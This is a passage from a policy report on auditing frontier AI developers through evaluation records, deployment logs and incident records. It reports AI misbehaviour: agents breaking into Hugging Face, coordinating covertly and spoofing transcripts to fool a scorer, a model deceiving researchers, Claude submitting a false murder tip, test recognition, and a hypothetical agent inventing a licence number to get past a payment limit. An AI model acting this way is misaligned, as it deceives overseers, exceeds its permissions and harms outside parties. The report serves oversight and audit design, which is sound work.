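The number of attempts a model gets and the tools it can use can change its score enormously. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a question on one attempt, it has about a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five. Both figures are accurate, but the second is more relevant to misuse because a criminal can try more than once. Tools matter for the same reason, since a criminal can use them too. Testers use the word "elicitation" to mean bringing out everything a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice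 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what potential misusers could manage. Auditors need the full record to see how hard a developer tried to elicit a model's capabilities.

Engineers can have good reasons to discard a run, such as a crash in the test network. But an engineer who has already seen the score could be picking the result, so the record should include the time of the decision.

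Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for the missing context, such as the main design choices and the reasons for them, because companies have strong incentives to game audits. Such a card would help readers interpret a score, but an auditor would still need the transcripts behind it.

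A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might argue that its model can't help a novice much with making a pathogen, because the model solved 12% of the evaluation questions, compared with 60% for trained biologists, and because filters block most requests on the subject. An auditor can check from the safety case alone whether the conclusion follows from the figures, but she needs the evaluation records to check whether the figures are correct.

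### Why records and new tests are both necessary

Evaluation records cover only the tests a developer chose to run. If a company tested its model's knowledge of viruses but not of toxins, the regulator can't learn about the toxins from those records, however good they are. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own measures, and not just validate the ones a company has chosen. Charnock and colleagues add that it is harder for a developer to cherry-pick runs when outsiders can repeat a test. To do so, outsiders need stable access to the same model even after newer versions have replaced it.

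New tests can't replace the records either, because a test run in December doesn't show whether the developer ran the required test before a June release, or what the model scored then.

A government without tests of its own may end up acting on tips. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think-tank memo in favour of mandatory vetting, describes how this happened in the United States. Another company found a way round the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable 5 and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. On 12 June 2026, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended the model worldwide. The weakness may have been serious, but no systematic evaluation had shown that Fable was riskier than other models, and the officials had no comparison showing whether competitors' models shared the weakness.

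Testing is expensive. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR, an evaluation nonprofit, used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a company's models) to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Third Way puts the budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, at $15 million. Fewer than 40 investigations of that size would use it up, leaving nothing for staff. OpenAI, the company under investigation, gave METR the credits for free, and METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An international regulator would need its own money for computing, and preferably a choice of models.

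### Reporting the lowest of five batches

A developer can mislead a regulator with true results by leaving some of them out. For example, if a model can solve half the tasks of a certain dangerous kind, the developer could test it on five batches of ten tasks and report only the batch with the lowest score.

The chance that all five batches reach a given score is the chance that one batch does, raised to the fifth power. Adding these chances up over every score from 1 to 10 gives the expected lowest score:

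E(lowest) = Σ P(one batch scores at least x)⁵, for x = 1 to 10

= 0.995 + 0.947 + 0.755 + 0.389 + 0.094 + 0.008 + … ≈ 3.2.

The developer would report about 32% for a model with a true rate of 50% without altering any answers, and running more batches would widen the gap.

| Batches of ten tasks | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 21% |

If a rule requires developers to hold back any model that solves 40% or more of the test tasks, a model that solves 50% on average should not be released. A developer that counted all 50 tasks together would have only a 6% chance of reporting a score below 40%. The chance would rise to 17% if the developer reported a single batch of ten, and to 61% if it reported the lowest score from five such batches. Scores vary less in larger batches, so the lowest score from five batches of 100 tasks would average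 44%.

A rerun alone wouldn't expose the trick. Suppose the regulator tests the model on 100 tasks and it solves 51. The developer can reply that it ran ten tasks and the model solved only three through bad luck. That is plausible, because a model that solves half of such tasks has a 17% chance of solving three or fewer out of ten. The auditor has to find the four batches the developer left out. She can compare the number of runs in the report with the servers' count of requests to that model during the test period, or ask the testers. It would be better still if the developer had to declare the number and size of the batches before starting, and then report all of them.

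### Who knew what before the release

Even complete test results don't show who read them. Suppose a model failed a required test in March and the company released it in April. The tester's report may have gone unread, or the head of product may have read it and released the model anyway. The results would be the same in both cases, so auditors couldn't tell from them whether the company was careless or broke the rule deliberately.

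Auditors can use decision records to tell these apart. Risk assessments set out what the company believed about the model, and auditors should ask for the drafts as well as the final version. If a risk went from "high" to "moderate" the day before launch, someone ought to be able to explain why. Board minutes show what the directors heard and when, but they tend to be short, and whoever writes them knows that outsiders may read them. Escalation messages (the emails, chats and tickets staff use to raise concerns with their superiors) are usually franker and carry a time stamp. Interviews cover what people only said aloud, but people forget things and protect themselves, so auditors should check their accounts against the messages.

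California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, will produce a useful record of internal safety warnings. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must give staff who handle serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers and violations. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. If an engineer reported in January that a model was dangerous, a director who voted to release it in June would find it hard to claim not to have known.

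The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps an auditor decide whom to interview. It asks signatories to define who oversees, owns, monitors and provides assurance about systemic risk. In the arrangement the Code presumes to be sufficient, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products. An auditor could ask that executive whether they objected to a release and, if so, what happened next.

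### Tracing the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. OpenAI expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help, but in internal tests the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Gangwar relied on the *Wall Street Journal*, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited the *New York Times*.

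An auditor should trace this decision even though it looks like a safety process working, because holding a model back reveals more about a company's real standards than launching one does. She would first look for a dated document that defines "the bar", to see whether OpenAI fixed the standard before the results came in. She would also compare results on the same tests for GPT-6 Astra, which came out earlier the same month. If Astra had come close to failing, or had never been given some of the tests, she would ask whether it should be on the market.

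Next, the auditor would establish which checkpoint the testers used, who first called the behaviour deceptive, who heard about it, whether anyone argued for launching, and who made the final decision. She would also check when the decision was made, because a company that stops a launch within days of a bad result has a different process from one that stops it after reporters start calling, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

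The auditor would also want to know what happened to the model after OpenAI cancelled its release. Cancelling a release doesn't delete the weights, and staff might go on using the model for research or coding. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*). The lineage records would show whether it descends from the shelved one. If it does, the auditor should check that OpenAI held it to the same standard and didn't train it on the tests its predecessor failed. A model can learn to pass particular tests and still have the behaviour they were meant to detect.

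### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would anywhere else. Research has weakened that assumption. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models for internal signs that they distinguish tests from ordinary use. The researchers trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. In all six models, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer, while guessing would score 0.5.

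A score just above 0.7 is far from reliable, and choosing the best layer inflates it. The probe may also have detected a superficial difference, such as test prompts being tidier than customers' prompts. In that case, the result shows that the difference is represented inside the models, but not that it affects their behavior.

Some models give a clearer sign by writing in their reasoning that they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a frontier model that did this so often that an outside evaluator considered its own tests unreliable and declined to assess the model's alignment. The paper also cites work suggesting that awareness grows with model size, so regulators shouldn't expect the problem to fade.

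Some tests are easier for models to recognise than others. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures both how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is. It uses transcripts from real use and from the evaluations that developers describe in their system cards (the reports they publish with new models). Li and colleagues calibrate the measurement separately for each model and adjust for differences in how the transcripts were generated, since either could distort a comparison. The tool works with any test written for Inspect, a widely used open-source testing program. A regulator could use it to identify and discard its most recognisable tests.

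Both papers concern models recognising tests, which is different from deliberately doing worse in them. The Code of Practice's definition of "deception" gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and under-performs. The evidence for recognition is much firmer than the evidence for deliberate underperformance. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, misbehaved during testing, so either it hadn't recognised those tests or recognising them didn't stop it.

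Recognition lowers the value of clean results in particular. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous habit, and that the test would reveal the habit nine times in ten. After a clean result, the chance falls to

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

Now suppose that a model with the habit recognises the test half the time, and behaves well whenever it does. The test then reveals the habit only 45% of the time, and after the same clean result the chance is

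0.2 × 0.55 / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8) ≈ 12%.

The clean result still has some value, but the remaining risk is five times as high as the auditor thought. Bad results lose much less of their value, because the model did what the transcript records.

The possibility that a model recognised it was being tested is a strong argument for keeping full transcripts. Years later, an auditor can search them for reasoning in which the model mentions a test, or measure how recognisable the prompts were. She can't do either with only a score. If the developer has also kept the checkpoint, she can repeat the test with more realistic prompts. The model may recognise the regulator's tests too, so the regulator can't simply discard the old results and trust its new ones.

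Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those assumptions fail. The Code similarly requires signatories to update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for its safety. One example is a development that undermines the external validity of their tests, meaning how well the results predict behaviour outside the test. A convincing paper showing that models easily recognise a popular benchmark could therefore oblige several companies to revise their reports.

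### What Europe and California require

The Code is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that signs the Code promises to give the AI Office a Model Report on each new model that poses systemic risk. SB 53 is binding law, and its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

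| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All results relevant to systemic risk, with the methods and scoring | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results |
| Transcripts | At least five random samples per relevant test, and more on request | None |
| Release decision | Why the risks are acceptable, and how the company decided to proceed | A published framework that covers how the company reviews assessments before deciding |
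| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, or a justification for having none | The extent of their involvement |
| Recipient | The AI Office, without redactions unless national security law requires them | The public, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety |
| Retention | Descriptions of tests and results for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market | Redacted material for five years |

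The EU list is much closer to what an auditor needs. The justification for going ahead is in effect a safety case, and it has to include the conditions under which it would no longer hold. "All results" should also cover the four missing batches in the example above, although a developer might say they were trial runs rather than results.

Five transcripts are very few. If the developer scored 5% of its transcripts wrongly, a random sample of five would have only a 23% chance of including a mistake, and the AI Office would need 59 to have a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more transcripts, and it should choose them itself. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can also launch the model with an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

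The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exemptions from using outside evaluators, one for models already shown to be comparably safe and one for companies that can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. If a company claims the second exemption, an auditor should ask to see the emails it sent while looking for evaluators.

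Shelved models largely fall outside both sets of rules. The Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, and the ten-year retention period starts on the same day. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra never goes on the market. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions on risk and show them to the AI Office on request, but the Code doesn't specify for how long. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could cover a shelved model that staff still use. Both sets of rules would work better if they required developers to keep the records of any decision on whether to release a model, starting from the date of the decision.

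SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. To disprove good faith, the Attorney General would need to show what the company knew, but the law contains no general duty to keep the records that would show it. The five-year rule covers only what a company redacts from a document it publishes, so it doesn't require the company to keep a transcript that was never in the document.

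Opinions differ on how much SB 53 lets the state verify. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more positive. It describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. The text of the law better supports the critics. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and lets the state review incident reports, but it gives no agency the power to demand test transcripts or run tests on a model.

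According to the Carnegie report, California still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The legislature has begun to address the first need. The Next Web reported in September that the legislature had passed SB 813, a bill requiring the state to certify, by January 2028, independent organisations that can test frontier models.

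The third gap affects evaluation records because a company that automates its research will probably have models write, run and grade its safety tests too. Signatories to the Code are already asked to describe how they use each model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a company could report a test result in its Californian summary without mentioning that an earlier version of the tested model graded it.

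## Deployment logs, telemetry and incident records

Auditors need records from the working system to find out how a model behaves in use and whether its safeguards are still running, because a developer can pass every required test and still switch off a safety filter a month after release. A deployment log lists individual events, such as each request and each answer. Telemetry consists of measurements that the system sends automatically, such as the number of errors per minute. An incident report is an account that someone writes after deciding that something went wrong.

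### The records of one task

Suppose a receptionist at a dental clinic asks an AI agent to buy 200 syringes from the usual supplier for no more than €100. The agent can use a web browser and the clinic's payment system. The log might look like this:

| Time | Kind of event | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Instruction | The receptionist's request, word for word |
| 10:02:40 | Tool call | The agent opens the supplier's online shop, which shows a price of €140 |
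| 10:03:05 | Permission check | The payment system refuses €140 because the limit is €100 |
| 10:03:52 | Tool call | The agent fills in an order form at a cheaper shop and invents a medical licence number |
| 10:03:53 | Filter trigger | A safety filter scores the form 0.93, above its cut-off of 0.80, and blocks it |
| 10:09:20 | Human intervention | The receptionist reads the alert and raises the limit to €150 |
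| 10:10:02 | Output | The agent reports that it has ordered the syringes from the usual supplier |

Anyone who read only the final output would think the task had gone smoothly. The log should also identify the model version and include the model's written reasoning, which may show whether the agent had identified the licence number as false.

The telemetry for those eight minutes would include one more filter trigger, one more refused payment and the average response time, but nothing about syringes or the clinic. There might be no incident report, because the filter stopped the form. If the form had gone through and somebody had noticed, the report would cover who was affected, what caused the mistake, when staff found out and what they changed.

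Companies keep some related records separately, including data from event recorders in robots, logs of staff access and break-ins, and data centre logs of chip use.

### Which rules the records help to verify

Limits on use are the rules that auditors can check most directly with deployment logs. For example, if a rule forbids agents to submit forms on government websites without a person's approval, the log shows each submission and whether anyone approved it. Telemetry could show only how many forms the agents submitted.

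Telemetry is more useful for checking that safeguards are still on. Suppose a service handles 2 million requests a day and its filter normally blocks 3 in 10,000, or about 600. If nothing changes, the daily count should fall between roughly 550 and 650 on 19 days out of 20. If it drops to 400 overnight, something has changed. The company may have gained a large group of harmless customers, or someone may have raised the filter's cut-off. The auditor can tell which from the log if each entry includes the score and the cut-off.

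The log also has to record what happened after the filter flagged an action, because a developer could leave a filter running and ignore its results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that looks for models trying to escape a testing environment. When triggered, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. An auditor could check that all three happened every time, and that the human acted on the alert.

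An auditor can detect undeclared model changes by comparing the version in each log entry with the developer's register of approved versions. If answers suddenly become shorter or faster on a day with no declared change, the auditor has reason to check which model file is on the servers. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They propose monitoring fast-changing parts, such as a service's settings, automatically and continuously, and reviewing slower-changing ones, such as governance, at intervals.

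To check whether the company met its incident-reporting duties, the auditor searches the log for events it should have reported and compares them with the reports it filed. She also needs the date staff first learned of each event, because reporting deadlines usually run from that date.

Internal deployment needs the same records, but companies may apply fewer safeguards to it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests that ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that the company's production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. A 2026 review also found gaps in the coverage of one laboratory's internal monitoring.

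### What EU law requires companies to record

The AI Act's detailed logging rules cover only high-risk systems, so they start on the two postponed dates for such systems.

| Duty | Who has it | Minimum or deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build automatic logging into the system (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems | Throughout the system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
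| Keep the logs under their control (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers, and the organisations that use the systems | Six months | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and the gravest disruptions | In practice, the same dates |
| Track, document and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

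Article 12 requires a system to record events that help to identify risks and substantial changes, but it specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The provider of a recruitment tool could therefore argue that it needs to log errors but not every ranking.

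The larger gap is for general-purpose models, whose providers have to document serious incidents but have no general duty under the Act to log ordinary use. A company that runs a coding agent therefore largely decides for itself what to record and when to delete it. The AI Office's new power to order a company to retain data helps only with records that still exist.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice accept firmer deadlines. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and keep their incident documentation for at least five years. The five days start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that seldom reads its logs has longer to report. A regulator could close this loophole by requiring companies to review certain events within a week, such as every time an agent sent something to an outside website.

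Six months is also a short time to keep logs. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. The incident had occurred in January. The records were test transcripts, which the high-risk rules don't cover, but a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had none left from January.

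Goyal and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A developer may therefore not have to report that its agent broke into another company during a test if nobody was injured.

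### How a hash chain reveals a deletion

Retention rules do little good if the company can secretly edit the records it keeps. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's fingerprint from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint, so deleting or changing an entry changes every later fingerprint.

In a toy version, the logging system turns the text of each entry into a three-digit number. It multiplies the previous entry's fingerprint by 31, adds the new entry's number, and keeps the last three digits as the new fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so the system uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

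| Entry | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent receives the instruction | 412 | 0 × 31 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2. The filter blocks the false form | 655 | 412 × 31 + 655 = 13,427 | 427 |
| 3. The agent reports the order | 238 | 427 × 31 + 238 = 13,475 | 475 |

The developer sends the last fingerprint, 475, to the regulator that evening. A month later, it deletes the second entry to hide the false licence number. The third entry now follows directly after the first, and its fingerprint becomes

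412 × 31 + 238 = 13,010, or 010.

The regulator recalculates the chain, gets 010 instead of 475, and knows that someone has altered the log, but it doesn't learn what the missing entry contained.

The regulator needs its own copy, because a developer that held the only one could recalculate the whole chain and present 010 as the original. A developer that sends a fingerprint once a day can still rewrite each day's entries until it sends that day's fingerprint. The toy formula is also easy to cheat, since changing the third entry's number to 703 would restore the 475. Real hash functions, such as SHA-256, make it practically impossible to find a replacement that fits.

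A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the developer had switched off logging for the second in which the filter blocked the form, the log would have had only two entries from the start. The developer would have sent 010 to the regulator on time, and every later check would have succeeded.

A chain also preserves entries that were false when the program wrote them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside report on the Hugging Face break-in, found that some agents had learned to make their transcripts show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained such a substitution. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

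All the substitutions METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents seem to have been trying to fool an automatic scoring program, not people, although a false entry misleads both. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in the incidents it reported, but a regulator shouldn't rely on agents to behave that way. It should require the logging program to run on a separate machine that the agent can't control, and to record what the tools did as well as what the agent asked them to do.

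To find unlogged events, auditors need records from someone other than the developer, such as the shop that received the order. They can also check that the log includes every test request they sent from ordinary customer accounts to find out which model is running. If the developer leaves out 1% of requests at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 test requests will be missing. This method fails if the developer omits only a type of request that the auditors didn't send.

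### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form as if it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

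Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the fullest chronology and dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip to 28 September. If that is right, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said it had informed them as soon as its technical review was complete.

The log entry that would have settled the matter existed from the first night. Anthropic had begun to review old test transcripts in July, but it started with cybersecurity tests and left supposedly lower-risk tests, including this one, until last. That order makes sense if the danger depends on what a model has been asked to do, but here it came from where the model sent its answer. A short list of every form that agents had submitted to outside websites, sorted by site owner, would have put a police department near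 the top.

Such a list might have prevented other mistakes. Novaknown cites reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. If somebody had noticed the application in May, Anthropic could have blocked the site before August.

A permission check would have worked better than a review. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". That last instruction left Claude to judge whether a false murder tip was destructive. A program between the model and the internet could have blocked all form submissions and logged each attempt. An auditor who compared the instructions with the permission checks before the test could have noticed that only the model's own judgment would keep it from submitting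 a form.

Records could also help settle what remains in dispute. Anthropic says Claude appears to have been producing example content, which fits its assigned task. The model's written reasoning from that night might confirm this. As for the last nine days, Novaknown reports that Anthropic ended the automated testing process on 28 September, so somebody already considered the matter serious. The messages between the engineers and whoever decided when to call the police would show what the review still had to establish.

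Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and several similar cases and rates their real-world impact as minimal. That describes the outcome fairly, but a spam filter in Philadelphia did much to limit the harm. An incident report should separately record how much harm occurred and what prevented more, because the next recipient may not have a spam filter.

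### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in exploiting software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside an internal store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently hoping to learn how the scoring program worked.

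OpenAI's report shows how much the company had already recorded.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advise that it can continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders find signs that someone has taken administrator control of the package store. OpenAI adds protections, and the tests resume on 7 July |
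| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

Fortune (2026) blamed inadequate monitoring, which did fail to alert the researchers running the test while their agents were breaking into another company. But OpenAI's systems had raised two alerts before the break-in began, and staff had traced the first to this test. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. More telemetry would not have fixed that problem. The useful record is the one from 27 June, showing what the on-call staff knew, why they let the test continue and whom they told. A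 rule requiring a senior person to review any such decision within a day might have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in.

A log of outgoing connections that identified the agent behind each one would also have helped. Until early July, many of the research programs shared a login for the package store, so a log that recorded only the login would have made hundreds of agents look like a single user. Each agent needs its own identity for the log to show which agent did what.

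The final link came from comparing two companies' records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that it had found an OpenAI server name and the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. If the two had compared server and account names then, they might have found the connection. An international incident register, perhaps run by a network of national response teams, could make such comparisons routine by letting companies search one another's lists of suspicious accounts in confidence.

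### What the outside investigators could establish

The three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days over three visits. Their seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they were given, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether the agents hid their actions, how they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The questions did not cover why staff had let the test continue on 27 June. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were explicitly out of scope.

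The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. An auditor with legal powers would have started with the alerts and investigated whatever they led to.

Better records would have saved the three researchers a good deal of their six days. The transcripts showed roughly when each agent had started and stopped, but not when it had taken each action. Including a timestamp in every log entry would have taken almost no extra resources. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct these times, so the researchers devised their own method and checked it against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

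The researchers also had to find out how complete the evidence was. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the limitations, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But they had only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because parts of many transcripts were missing. This was partly because resets of the agents' working environments had erased recent activity.

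This is a good example for a regulator to follow. The message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so the researchers could use one to measure the gaps in the other. One weakness is that both records came from OpenAI. Another is that the copy of the message board dated from 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to alter it, though METR thought it unlikely that they had changed much.

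### Broad access and private conversations

The case for giving auditors broad access to logs is that nobody knows in advance which entries will matter. A transcript from a random web-browsing test looked unimportant until it turned out to contain a false murder tip. If the company chooses which transcripts to hand over, auditors will see only what it already considered relevant.

The argument against letting auditors read deployment logs is that they contain details of people's private lives. Users ask chatbots about symptoms, debts, divorces and crimes they fear being accused of. Most of these conversations have nothing to do with the rules being audited. A patient who learned that officials from several countries might read the conversation could reasonably decide not to ask. A government could also use log access for surveillance, searching for its critics and calling the search a safety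 audit. For similar privacy reasons, EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it.

An auditor can examine logs in several ways, which reveal different amounts about users and lose different kinds of evidence.

| Method | What the auditor sees | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Every request, action and answer | The users' privacy, and any realistic chance of reading it all |
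| Random samples | A few complete conversations | Nearly all rare events, and the privacy of the users in the sample |
| Aggregate counts | Totals, such as blocked requests per day | The context, and anything the company's categories don't cover |
| Search by the auditee's own AI | Conversations or summaries that the model selects | Whatever the model misses or misdescribes |

Full transcripts quickly add up to more than people can read. The Hugging Face case involved roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each were two million tokens, they would total about 2 billion words, and one person reading full-time would need around 65 years to finish them.

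Random samples of logs miss rare events, just as samples of training data do. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If ten of those transcripts contained such a case, an auditor sampling at random would have to read about 125 million transcripts (26%) for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

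Aggregate counts reveal the least about users, although a count of one can still identify somebody if the category is narrow, such as questions about a rare disease from a small town. They work well for detecting that someone has weakened a filter. But they include only what the filter caught, so a day with no triggers might mean either that nobody made a dangerous request or that the filter missed every one.

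Only AI search can cover hundreds of millions of conversations without people reading them, but it loses evidence in less obvious ways. Anthropic's earlier scan found three incidents and missed the fourth. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. When one agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description, the model's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied.

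An auditor can estimate how many violations a log search misses by planting test cases. She writes 200 artificial conversations that break a rule, mixes them with real ones, and counts how many the search finds. If it finds 150, it probably misses about a quarter of similar violations. She should write the test cases herself and keep them secret, or the company could tune the search to find them. Her estimate will be too low if real violations are harder to recognise than hers.

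The auditor should also write the questions. In a similar research project, outside partners proposed questions for an Anthropic tool that analyses user conversations. Anthropic first ran the tool on a public collection of chats so that the partners could check the results before Anthropic used it on any user data. Its staff also helped put the questions into a form the tool could run, and assessed the proposals for legal risk. That help is reasonable in a research partnership, but in an audit the company would be helping to word questions about itself. The auditors would therefore need staff who can operate the tool without the company's help.

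These methods work best in sequence. The auditor starts with counts, runs her own searches where the counts look odd, and opens individual conversations, with names removed, only when a search gives her a specific reason. The exception is a small random sample of the conversations the search didn't select, which she reads to estimate what it missed. Reading this sample still intrudes on a few innocent users, so the law should say how many conversations she may open this way.

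A company can delete the text of conversations on schedule without breaking a hash chain if each entry contains a fingerprint of the conversation instead of its text. It should add a secret random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint, or someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the fingerprint. After the deletion, an auditor can still see when the conversation took place and can verify any copy that the user or someone else has kept.

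The privacy argument is much weaker for a company's internal tests. The Philadelphia tip and the Hugging Face break-in both came from tests in which the agents were working for their own developer, and OpenAI says the break-in did not affect its customers' data. Transcripts of such tests can contain trade secrets or data the agents took from others, but they rarely contain users' private conversations, such as a patient's questions about her symptoms. Auditors should therefore get full transcripts of internal agents' work by default, and a company that refuses on privacy grounds should have to identify the people it is protecting.

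## Computing hardware and supply-chain records

Hardware is the main cross-check on everything else a developer tells an auditor, because transcripts, checkpoints and version registers cover only the models the developer declares. Training a model in secret still requires chips, which are hard to hide because they have to be manufactured and shipped, and they fill rooms and use a lot of electricity. An auditor who knows how many chips a developer has and how they were used can calculate an upper limit on its undeclared work.

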